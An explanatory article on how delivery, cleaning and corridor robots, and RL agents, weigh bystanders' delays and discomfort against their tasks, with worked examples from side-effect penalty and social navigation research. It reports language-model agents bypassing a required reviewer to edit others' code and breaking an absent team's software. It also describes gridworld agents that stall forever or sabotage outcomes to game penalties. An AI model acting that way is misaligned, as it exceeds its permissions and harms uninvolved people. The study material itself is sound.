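# How robots should weigh minor disruption to bystanders against their task

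## Bystanders and the costs a robot can put on them

Robots now carry meals along sidewalks, mop airport floors and take supplies around hospitals. People in those places are busy with other things, and the robots sometimes get in their way, for example by holding someone up at a door or beeping until a conversation stops. Anyone who builds, runs or regulates such a robot has to decide how much it should slow its work to avoid this.

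Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, observed an ordinary case on the sidewalks of Seoul. When someone is standing in a delivery robot's path, the robot honks like a car or announces in a polite female voice, "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." The person steps aside and the robot carries on. The person loses perhaps two seconds, which few people would complain about. The robot could have stopped or gone around instead, but then a customer's lunch would have arrived a little later. How much delay should the customer accept to spare a stranger the trouble?

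The stranger here is a bystander, someone who shares a space with a robot but neither asked for its task nor takes part in it. The task owner is the person or organization the robot works for, here the delivery company and its customer. The lost seconds are a minor disruption, which is a small, usually brief burden on a bystander, such as a delay, a detour, a blocked path, an interruption, noise or unease. Serious injury, loss of privacy and loss of work are larger harms that need different arguments.

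### Who counts as a bystander

Research on human-robot interaction (HRI) developed in laboratories, where each participant has a reason to deal with the robot. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a workshop call for papers, asked the field to also study people who merely happen to be near a robot, and called them "incidentally copresent persons". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same term in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* and explain that, unlike a robot's human teammates, these people had no prior intention of engaging with the robot, share no goal with it, and have no obligation to it.

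Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed delivery robots in two English towns for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, and became wary of labels such as "incidental" for the people the robots pass. A window cleaner is incidental only from the robot designer's point of view, because the cleaner is already at work when the robot happens to turn up. This objection is fair, and it affects estimates of how much a robot disrupts people, since what they lose by stepping aside depends on what they were doing.

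Whether someone is a bystander also depends on the occasion. An office worker who orders lunch by robot on Monday is a task owner, but becomes a bystander on Tuesday when walking behind a robot that is carrying someone else's order. The café employee who loads the robot takes part in its task, so the definition doesn't cover the extra work at the counter.

A customer has agreed to the service and gets lunch from it, but a bystander has not agreed and benefits less, if at all. Some bystanders do benefit. For example, travelers who had to walk around the cleaning robots filmed at an airport for *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) got a cleaner floor. Customers and shops deal with the robot through a phone app, as Pelikan and colleagues point out, while people on the street have only its movements to go by. A customer with a late order knows which company to write to, but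 a pedestrian who had to step off the curb often does not know whom to tell or whether anyone is listening. A company can therefore learn a good deal about the time its robot loses but very little about the time other people lose, unless it measures that too.

How much the missing consent matters depends on the stakes. Because a falling drone can hurt someone, EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* (2020), a guidance page from the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets strict conditions for counting a person as involved. The person must have given explicit individual consent, have received safety instructions, and be free to keep an eye on the aircraft. A notice printed on an event ticket is not enough, and people on a beach or in a park remain uninvolved.

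*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of trash-barrel robots steered by hidden operators, reports that the team sought consent afterward from people it had recorded actively interacting with the robots. It did not ask passersby who were only incidentally involved, because it judged those interactions trivial. Each one probably was trivial, and it would be impossible to get everyone's consent for each encounter on a sidewalk, whether with a robot or a person pushing a stroller. But the impossibility of asking does not show that people would have agreed, and it leaves whoever programs the robot to decide how to treat their interests.

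### Kinds of disruption and their units

Each kind of minor disruption has a natural unit.

| Kind of disruption | What happens to the bystander | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slows or stops while the robot goes by | Seconds lost |
| Detour | Walks around the robot | Extra meters walked |
| Blocked path | Cannot use a door, ramp or aisle until the robot moves | Seconds blocked, or number of blockages |
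| Interruption | Breaks off work or talk to deal with the robot | Number of interruptions |
| Noise | Hears a motor, horn or alert | Sound level in decibels |
| Unease | Feels crowded, startled or unsure where the robot will go | Rated discomfort on a questionnaire |

Seconds and meters look like the easy ones, but they mean little without a baseline, the state of the world against which one measures the effect. People on a crowded sidewalk delay each other with no robot in sight. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, deal with this in simulation by running every encounter twice, with the robot and without it, and subtracting. For pedestrian *j* the added delay is

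Δ*T*ⱼ = *T*ⱼ(with robot) − *T*ⱼ(without robot),

and they define added distance the same way. The choice of an empty slot as the baseline is open to argument. If a human courier with a hand truck would otherwise have made the delivery, people would have lost some seconds to the courier as well, and against that baseline the robot might cost them nothing extra.

Unease is harder to measure because researchers usually have to ask people about it. In the hallway study *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), participants rated their discomfort on the RoSAS questionnaire. Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues (2025) call reports from people who have just experienced the encounter the gold standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, a review of social navigation, the field that designs robot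 movement around people for comfort and social norms as well as collision avoidance. They also warn that the more feedback researchers request, the more they disturb the scene they are trying to measure.

So researchers rely instead on measures a sensor can record, most often the smallest distance between robot and person, though that may not be the best choice. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) compared several such measures over 158 trials. Comfort had a distance correlation (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.27 with the shortest projected time to collision and 0.22 with the smallest distance. Both correlations are low and close together, so I would not rely much on the ranking.

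 The result does fit a common experience, though: a robot that stays a meter away can still alarm people by closing in fast.

Standard metrics also make bystanders' losses easy to overlook. Francis and colleagues recommend a list of computable metrics in which time to goal and path length are measured for the robot. The closest metric to a bystander's delay is "aggregated time", which covers a chosen set of cooperating agents.

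### Three ways to decide at a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a doorway just as five people arrive from the other side. If it pulls over to let them through, it loses 20 seconds. If it goes first, each person waits 3 seconds.

One way to decide is to add up the costs. The robot multiplies the bystanders' total by a bystander weight, *w*, and goes first if the result is smaller than its own cost:

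*w* × (5 × 3) < 20.

With a weight of 1, the robot goes because 15 is less than 20, but with a weight of 2, it waits because 30 is more than 20. The decision changes at a weight of 20/15, or about 1.33. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) build weights of this kind into a simulated agent's reward and call them "caring coefficients."

The argument for a weight of 1 is that a lost second matters equally whoever loses it. When the robot waits 20 seconds, the customer loses that time, not the robot. The argument for a higher weight is that the customer chose the service and can expect some lateness as part of it, whereas the five people at the door get nothing in return for their wait. That seems a good reason to go above 1, but it does not establish how far above, and a very high weight would leave the robot standing at every busy door.

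A robot's delay also matters more on some tasks than on others. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which getting there matters more than politeness. If each second of that robot's delay counts ten times as much as a second of delay to a lunch delivery, its side of the comparison rises from 20 to 200, and it should go first at any weight below about 13.

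Real encounters also offer more than two options, and the option that delays the robot most may not be the best one for pedestrians. Tan and colleagues tested three steering methods on the same simulated sidewalks, crossings and bottlenecks. When the robot reacted only to imminent conflicts, its trips averaged 22.9 seconds and pedestrians lost an average of 1.25 seconds each. When it pulled aside early and waited, its trips took 5.5 seconds longer and the average pedestrian saved about 0.2 seconds. If a second of pedestrian delay counts the same as a second of robot delay (a weight of 1), yielding early would be worthwhile only with about 29 pedestrians per trip. A third method, which assumes both sides will adjust a little, did better than early yielding on both measures, with trips of 24.2 seconds and a mean pedestrian delay of 0.65 seconds. However, the robot hit walls or other fixtures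 in 7% of runs with this method. The pedestrians were also simulated, and the trip times count every failed run as 45 seconds, which particularly raises the average for the early-yielding robot because it timed out in 13% of runs.

A constraint, by contrast, is a limit the robot may not cross however much its task would gain. If the rule is to always yield to people, the robot at the doorway waits whatever the weight, even if the delay were 200 seconds. This rule is easy to state and check, but a steady stream of people can hold the robot there indefinitely. A softer constraint, such as never making anyone wait more than 5 seconds, would let the robot go first here, but someone would have to justify the choice of 5 seconds.

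The third way is to follow a social norm, a shared expectation about acceptable conduct in a place. At many doors, people coming out go before people going in. A robot that follows this custom waits if the five are on their way out and goes first if they are on their way in, regardless of how many seconds anyone loses. Francis and colleagues note that many norms are conventions, like driving on the left or the right, where neither side is better but everyone gains from keeping to the same one. People can anticipate a robot that follows the custom more easily than one that recalculates the delays at each door and goes first only on some days. The weakness is that many situations have no settled custom, especially for robots.

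In practice the three get mixed. Francis and colleagues define social navigation in a way that reads like a constraint, since the robot should reach its goal without worsening the experience of those around it. Taken literally, this forbids the robot from going first at the doorway even if that delays each person by only 3 seconds. Yet in the same review they treat comfort, politeness and similar qualities as objectives to optimize alongside the task, with weights that depend on context, which is a weighted sum. They add that the best way to weight multiple metrics remains an open question.

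### What the sum leaves out

The total delay is 15 seconds whether five people wait 3 seconds each or one person waits 15. A robot could instead consider only the largest individual delay, similar to a worst-off rule that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider. It would then go ahead of the five people at any weight below about 6.7, but ahead of the one person only at a weight below 1.33. However, this rule ignores how many people are waiting, so fifty people waiting 3 seconds each would count the same as one person waiting 3 seconds.

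In simulations by Tan and colleagues, the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians lost about four times as much time as the average. The ranking of steering methods by pedestrian delay also depended on who the pedestrians were. When the team put its 202 synthetic personas under a deadline and changed nothing else about them, that ranking reversed in 22.4% of comparisons between two methods. Rankings by the robot's own travel time reversed in only 8.6%, so a company that tracked only its robot's travel time would miss most of the change.

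A single encounter at a doorway doesn't show how often a robot has delayed the same person. The delivery riders, sanitation workers and building managers whom Cheon and Shin interviewed meet the robots as part of their daily routine, while other people meet one occasionally. Someone who loses 3 seconds twice a day over 250 working days loses 25 minutes a year, while a one-time visitor loses 3 seconds. A robot that scores each encounter separately will treat the two identically, and it may keep choosing the same convenient door and delaying the same person.

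The sum also omits whether anyone agreed. A robot can't easily tell five people who step back gladly from five who step back because it kept coming. Pelikan and colleagues call such small adjustments accommodation work and caution that accommodation does not imply acceptance. This matters for any company that sets the weight given to bystanders by watching how people behave. If it treats every step aside as a sign that the disruption was minor, it will give people less weight the more readily they give way.

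## A simulated agent that counts other agents' losses

At the doorway, the robot could compare 20 seconds with 15 because the example supplied both numbers. A working robot chooses among thousands of possible movements, and nobody can list in advance how much each one would disrupt everyone nearby. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, have looked for a general formula that makes an agent avoid needless disruption. They tested most of the candidates in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

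After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. If every step earns −1 and the run ends at the exit, the best policy is to take the shortest route there. Nothing else affects the score, so the agent will walk through a flower bed to save one step. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. If the reward measures only travel time, the car earns more by driving through the puddle fast.

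The designer could subtract points for splashing, then for blocking ramps, and so on, but the list would always be incomplete.

### Penalizing change in general

A side-effect penalty is an attempt to avoid writing the list. It subtracts an amount for any change the agent causes outside its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

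task reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and *β* sets how much that distance matters. They prefer this to a constraint because some tasks require damage. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too. With a suitable *β*, the seconds saved by walking through the vase are not worth the penalty, while the omelette is.

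The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In one of the team's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the world can never return to it once the customer eats the sushi. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt, and the customer goes without lunch because of a penalty meant to prevent disruption.

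Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But under this comparison, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to undo the rescue.

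The moment-by-moment comparison also removes some incentives to tidy up, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). In their example, an agent on its way to a store opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The comparison penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent leaves it open. This is a serious defect when the concern is minor disruption, because being considerate often means putting things back.

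### Whose options the penalties protect

The 2018 paper measures the distance in this formula by relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, this measure compares how easily the agent could get there from the current state and from the baseline, and then averages the losses in reachability. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

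*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of extra goals in place of states. The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing. The goals can be random. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in a corner.

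The future-task method in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent a bonus based on how well it could do a possible later task after finishing the current one. An agent that breaks the vase loses the bonus for any later task that involves putting flowers in it. With this bonus alone, the agent again interfered to keep the sushi from being eaten, because an eaten dish can't be used in later tasks. It stopped interfering when the team counted a later task only to the extent that the agent could also have achieved it after doing nothing.

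All three methods measure what the agent itself could still do. That protects other people when their options depend on the same things as the agent's. For example, breaking a vase leaves it broken for everyone. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, bumping into a pacing human permanently removes the human from the grid, which can also change what the agent can achieve. But when someone waits 3 seconds for a robot to clear a doorway, the robot can do everything afterward that it could do before.

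The mismatch can be much larger than 3 seconds. For example, an agent that carries around the only key to a workshop can go in or put the key back whenever it likes, so it has lost almost no options, while everyone else is locked out.

### One key, two agents

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built a gridworld around this situation. Their method, in *Be Considerate*, adds the rewards that other agents can expect to the acting agent's own. In the basic version, the acting agent finishes its task before anyone else arrives. It receives *α*₁ times its ordinary reward at every step, and on the last step it also receives

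*γ* × *α*₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(final state).

*V* is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onward. The agent does not know who will come next or what they will need, so the formula averages over several possible value functions, weighting each by its probability P(*V*). The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, unless it equals 1. The two *α*s are the caring coefficients, and if *α*₁ is 1, *α*₂ is the bystander weight.

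In the Craft World gridworld, each agent has to make a box and leave. It needs wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, and there is only one key. When the agents came one after the other, a first agent with a weight of 0 left with the key. With a small positive weight, it put the key back before leaving. With larger weights, it also gave up 12 points to carry extra wood to the factory for the next agent, and it left the key near the door where the next agent would enter. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle weight. Beyond that, the first agent gave up a lot of its own reward to spare the second agent work that would have reduced the second's reward by the same amount or less.

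The team's other experiment, in which both agents moved around at the same time, more closely resembles a robot among people. Only the acting agent learned, and at each step it received its own reward plus *α*₂ times the other agent's. The other agent followed a fixed script, and if the key was missing, it collected its wood and hammer and waited where the key should have been. The experiment had three outcomes, depending on *α*₂.

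| Weight *α*₂ | What the acting agent does | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switching points follow from the rewards. The acting agent's score is its own reward plus *α*₂ times the other's:

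- leaving with the key: −24 − 123*α*₂
- returning the key: −25 − 33*α*₂
- letting the second agent go first: −33 − 25*α*₂

Returning the key scores higher than leaving with it when 90*α*₂ > 1, which means *α*₂ must be above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first scores higher than returning the key when 8*α*₂ > 8, which means *α*₂ must be above 1.

The acting agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90. It will do this even if it counts other agents' losses at only 2% of its own, so nearly all the damage in the first row comes from giving those losses little or no weight. At a weight of 1, the acting agent switches to going second, which loses it 8 points and saves the other agent 8. This changes who waits but leaves the total at −58.

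Most disputes over minor disruption resemble the second switch. Few people would defend a robot that walks off with the only key, but it is much less clear whether a robot should lose 8 seconds to save a stranger 8 seconds. Craft World shows what an agent does at each weight, but not which weight, above or below 1, is right.

### A fence around the garden

A high weight can also harm people other than the one it protects. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, three agents want to reach an exit and lose 1 point for each step. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells the example and calls two of the agents Alice and Bob. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The third is the acting agent, which gives Bob's losses the same weight as its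 own.

If Alice's weight is 0, the acting agent walks through her flowers, and if it is 1, the agent takes the longer path. If her weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence around the garden, and Bob has to take the longer path too.

The error came from giving Alice's losses too much weight. Suppose the fence stops Bob from walking through the garden once. Without weighting, it saves Alice 20 points but loses 50 points plus the penalty for Bob's extra steps. A weight of 10 turns Alice's 20 points into 200, which makes the fence look worthwhile. Any weight above 2.5 plus a twentieth of Bob's penalty has the same effect.

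Bob is also a bystander, and he gets nothing for the longer walk. A delivery robot could similarly inconvenience others by stopping whenever one nervous pedestrian comes near, so that everyone behind it has to step around. Giving everyone a weight of 10 would not settle the matter, because the robot would still have to trade Alice's flowers against Bob's steps, and the answer would depend on how the designer scored each.

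### Putting different losses on one scale

Those scores are hard to justify. In Craft World, the second agent's −123 includes a 100-point loss for never finishing its box. The designers could have chosen a smaller loss without changing anything about the key, the factory or the agents' movements. With a loss of 20 points, the second agent's total would have been −43, returning the key would have saved it 10 points rather than 90, and the switching weight would have been 1/10. With a loss of 10 points, returning the key would have saved it nothing.

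Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that the caring coefficients could correct for this, but add that suitable values may be hard to find. A coefficient used this way both converts one party's units into another's and sets how much that party matters. An engineer who reads a weight of 3 in a robot's settings cannot tell whether someone decided that pedestrians deserve priority or that one second of a pedestrian's time is worth three of the robot's points.

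Seconds are the easiest loss to compare because both sides can lose them. Comparing seconds with unease is harder. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) tries to avoid that comparison. Its agent estimates how well it would do in the other party's place, then takes a weighted average of that estimate and its own prospects. A "selfishness" setting determines how much its own prospects count. At 0.5 both count equally, which is a bystander weight of 1, and at 0.25 the other party counts three times as much as the agent.

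The team tested this with a simulated robot sharing a room with a cat, where either could harm the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, though they took longer to learn to survive. Swapping places makes sense for a collision, which is bad for both. It makes much less sense for a beep that startles someone, because the robot still has a robot's reward after the swap and loses nothing when another robot beeps at it.

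### Where the weight comes from

*Be Considerate* leaves the weight for the designer to choose. The 2024 paper by Alamdari and colleagues offers a way to interpret it in a related version of the method, where the agent earns a bonus for leaving others able to carry out some activity. In that version, the weight is how much of its own reward the agent will give up to keep the activity possible. This makes the number easier to discuss, because a company can ask whether it would delay a delivery by 30 seconds to keep a ramp clear, though it still has to decide how much a clear ramp is worth.

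Research on side-effect penalties offers some procedures for setting the weight, but they mostly serve a different purpose. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. The possibility of such an error is a reason for general caution, but it has no direct bearing on what a robot owes a pedestrian.

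In their future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full reward for the current task, or at least 90% of it in the version that used approximations. A robot that followed this rule would be as considerate of bystanders as it could be with little or no loss in its performance on the task.

Tuning can also fail to find a weight that works. A common approach is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight while the agent is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of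 undesirable outcomes. This would help when the useful range is narrow, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how often they are acceptable.

Another option is to cap the task's loss. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this cap "slack". If a delivery should take 600 seconds and the slack is 5%, the robot can use up to 30 extra seconds to reduce side effects. It could wait 20 seconds for the five people at the doorway, but it would then have only 10 seconds left at the next door, even if fifty people were coming through. Slack is easy to explain to a customer and needs no conversion between the customer's delay and the side effects. However, it puts the task first by design, and it allows the same delay on a crowded street as on an empty one.

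Surveys could inform the choice if they ask the bystanders who would be affected. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) analyzed 180 responses about a household robot with side effects such as spraying water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. About 77% of respondents were willing to tolerate such effects. But they answered as users, so their answers are weak evidence of what a neighbor would tolerate who hears the noise and gets no benefit from the robot.

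### Baselines and the worst-off

A designer who counts other agents' rewards still has to choose a baseline. The basic formula in *Be Considerate* has none, so it rewards the agent for helping people as well as for not harming them. A delivery robot with that reward might abandon its delivery to carry a stranger's groceries if others' rewards were weighted heavily enough. To prevent this, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that credits each possible value function only up to its value at the start, so the agent loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better than they were.

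They compared this version with two others in a gridworld where several agents take turns playing with a doll and each has to walk to wherever the last one left it. An acting agent that maximized the average left the doll close to most of the others. One that maximized the worst case left it where the longest walk any agent would face was as short as possible. The version with the baseline left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent.

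The seemingly modest choice of leaving the doll alone assumes that the starting position was fair. If a robot has been parked across a ramp all morning, leaving it there counts as harmless when harm is measured against how things stood this morning. Using "the robot does nothing" as the baseline is also a problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is dangerous for a car on a highway. A sidewalk robot that does nothing is only in the way, but that is the disruption at issue here. For minor disruption, the robot's absence seems a better baseline than its inactivity.

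A possible compromise between the average and the worst case is the generalized Gini rule that Alamdari and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose the worse-off of two people counts double. If one loses 10 seconds and the other 2, the weighted loss is 22. If both lose 6, it is 18, although the unweighted total is 12 in both cases. Unlike a rule based only on the worst-off person's loss, this one still counts the smaller losses. Alamdari and colleagues also mention voting within a group. Voting by rank would avoid comparing one person's seconds with another's unease, but it would ignore how much each person minded.

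### An agent that never finishes

The basic formula counts other agents' prospects only when the acting agent finishes. If every way of finishing leaves someone badly off, the agent can avoid counting that harm by never finishing.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the agent loses points at every step, can finish from every state, and counts later rewards in full (*γ* = 1). An endless run then has an infinite loss, so any way of finishing is better. With discounting, the proof no longer applies. At *γ* = 0.99, an endless run that loses 1 point per step has a total loss of only 100 points, so an agent facing a weighted loss of 150 for finishing now would do better to wander forever. The team lists this incentive among the method's limitations.

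Penalties on the agent's own options have a similar flaw. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any of its extra goals. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1. The goal is worth 1 point, so the net reward is 1 minus the penalty's weight, and the agent never goes to the goal if that weight is above 1.

The version for agents that act at the same time counts losses as they happen, so the acting agent can't postpone them by stalling. This version better fits a robot on a sidewalk, but it requires the robot to know or guess what each passerby is losing at every moment. The paper does not cover how an agent could get realistic estimates of other people's rewards.

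### From gridworlds to language models

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The worlds were tiny, and the other agents followed fixed scripts, whereas a pedestrian who has met the same robot ten times may start walking on the other side of the street. The penalty methods did scale up somewhat. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. On one set of levels, the agent earned 98% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. With a high enough penalty weight, it stopped moving altogether. The side effects were damage to patterns of green cells, and the method did not model any other agent.

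In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user move around a grid while a bystander pursued its own goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the setup. The paper counts any net reduction, so these figures measure how common the effect was, not how serious.

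They also explain that a measure based on reachable states can miss such a loss because a state may remain possible even though the bystander can no longer bring it about. In their office example, an assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Colleagues might still get a room if the manager cancels, but their own actions now have little effect on whether they get one.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) examines a similar question in agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Pairs of agents worked on separate tasks in a shared collection of code. Each agent owned some files, and an agent that needed a change to the other's file was supposed to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, the owner could still make the change as a favor. On some tasks, the obvious change would break software belonging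 to an absent team that had no say, which makes that team a bystander. The owner could always do the same favor in a harmless way.

The researchers tested several remedies on these tasks with one OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna. With no remedy, the owner did the favor in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favors harmed the absent team. A penalty for harmful favors cut the harmful share to 24.1%, but favors fell to 70.5% of tasks, and the share of requesting agents that completed their task fell by the same amount. The other remedy was feedback after something broke. When the feedback identified the exact code responsible, the harmful share fell to 20.7% while favors rose to 87%. Each condition had 200 tasks, so the percentages translate into these counts:

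| Remedy | Favors | Harmful favors | Harmless favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback listing all recently edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback identifying the code at fault | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty and the more precise feedback did about the same amount of harm to the absent team, with 34 broken services against 36. The feedback also led to 31 more harmless favors, so its advantage was mainly for the agents asking for help. An employer might object to all of these favors, since each one bypassed the reviewer.

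A stricter remedy, tested on a different mix of tasks, was to tell agents to edit only the files their own task required. This worked like a constraint and eliminated all favors, even harmless ones.

The results come from one model, and models differed a good deal. In the main experiment, which had no remedies, Claude-Sonnet-5.5 harmed the absent team in at most 1.4% of its favors on such tasks, while Gemini-3.7-Flash did so in up to 75.2%. Still, the advantage of precise feedback makes sense, because an agent can learn from it what to change, and not just that something it did was harmful. A delivery robot, for example, would learn that it blocked a particular ramp at 9:14, rather than just receiving a lower score for the morning.

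That information is harder to get on a sidewalk, because pedestrians have no equivalent of the automated tests that failed when a favor broke the absent teams' software.

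## Robots passing people in corridors

A robot in a corridor has no information about how much a disruption would matter to the person coming toward it, so its designers substitute two things it can measure, the person's distance and how fast the gap is closing. They combine these measurements with the robot's own progress in a formula, and the formula's weights largely determine how far the robot moves over.

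### How a planner scores a path

Most robots plan a rough route on a map and use a program called a local planner to choose their movements for the next few seconds. In the dynamic window approach, a widely used method, the planner lists the combinations of speed and turning rate that the robot could reach in time, then traces and scores the path each would produce. The robot starts along the path with the lowest score, and the planner repeats the process a fraction of a second later.

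Martini, Ostuni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning*, score each path as

*J* is a weighted sum of five costs: social (weight 2.0), obstacle (2.0), distance (1.0), speed (0.8) and heading (0.6).

The distance and heading costs reflect progress, since they rise when a path leaves the robot far from the next point on its route or facing away from it. The speed cost penalizes slow movement, the obstacle cost covers the risk of collision, and the social cost accounts for people. *Navigating the Crowd* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) adds costs that favor smooth motion, including one that grows when the robot's speed changes abruptly from one command to the next.

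The social weight of 2.0 serves as a bystander weight. A human expert fine-tuned all five weights. Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings*, report that hand-engineered formulas dominate industrial use because they are reliable and easy to combine with other software. So an engineer tuning a robot's motion may well be deciding how much it gives up for bystanders.

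Martini and colleagues also trained a program to reset the weights twice a second according to the surroundings, with the social weight varying between 0.5 and 3.0. The robot can therefore give the same person up to six times as much weight in one spot as in another. There is a case for this, because trying to keep a distance that is easy in a lobby could stop the robot entirely in a narrow passage. But the team also chose the coefficients of the reward the program learned from, so they still had to judge how much people's comfort should count.

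### Social work for a near and a far pass

The social cost in this formula comes from the social force model, which *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) introduced to simulate crowds. In the model, walkers move as if forces attracted them to their destination and repelled them from walls and other people. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* explains that the force represents a person's own motivation to speed up or slow down.

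In *Navigating the Crowd*, the repulsive force between a robot and a person is

*F* = *A* × (*f*₁ × *n*₁ + *f*₂ × *n*₂).

*A* sets the overall strength. The direction *n*₁ combines the line between the two with their relative velocity, and *n*₂ is perpendicular to it. The braking part *f*₁ slows a walker, and the steering part *f*₂ makes them swerve. Both depend on the angle of approach and fade exponentially with distance. The planner uses the formula to predict how each person would react to each path the robot might take.

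Social work adds up the sizes of these forces along a path. Martini and colleagues define it as

social work = *W*ᵣ + Σ *W*ᵢ,

where *W*ᵣ is the total force on the robot from people and obstacles, and *W*ᵢ is the total force the robot exerts on person *i*.

Suppose a robot and a person walk past each other, and the planner checks the force at five moments, when they are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 meters apart along the corridor. For simplicity, this example ignores the walls and sets the force to 2 × e^(−*d*/0.5), where *d* is the distance between the robot and the person. These parameters are invented. Their paths are half a meter apart in the near pass and a meter apart in the far pass.

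| Separation along the corridor | Near pass: distance | Near pass: force | Far pass: distance | Far pass: force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m (twice) | 2.06 m | 0.032 | 2.24 m | 0.023 |
| 1 m (twice) | 1.12 m | 0.214 | 1.41 m | 0.118 |
| 0 m (once) | 0.50 m | 0.736 | 1.00 m | 0.271 |
| Total over five moments | | 1.228 | | 0.553 |

In this simplified version, the person exerts the same force on the robot, so both totals double, giving social work of about 2.46 for the near pass and 1.11 for the far one. If swinging wide adds 2 points to the robot's other penalties, the planner will choose the wider path at any social weight above 2/1.35, or about 1.48. The robot therefore swings wide at the expert's weight of 2.0 but passes close to the person at a weight of 0.5.

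Half of the social work in this example is force on the robot, which poorly measures what the person loses. *Navigating the Crowd* instead counts only the forces on people and squares each one before adding them. With the numbers above, the penalty for the near pass is then 6.2 times that for the far pass, compared with 2.2 times without squaring. Squaring is a choice about fairness that is easy to miss in code. It makes a planner more likely to disturb several people mildly to avoid crowding one.

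### Social work in a real room

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight planners on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory in Turin. Thirty volunteers took part in eight kinds of encounter, such as passing in a hallway or crossing the robot's path, with five runs per planner for each kind. Of the 320 runs, 278 succeeded. In the others, the robot hit a person in 7, hit a wall or other fixture in 8, ran out of time in 24, and failed for software reasons in 3.

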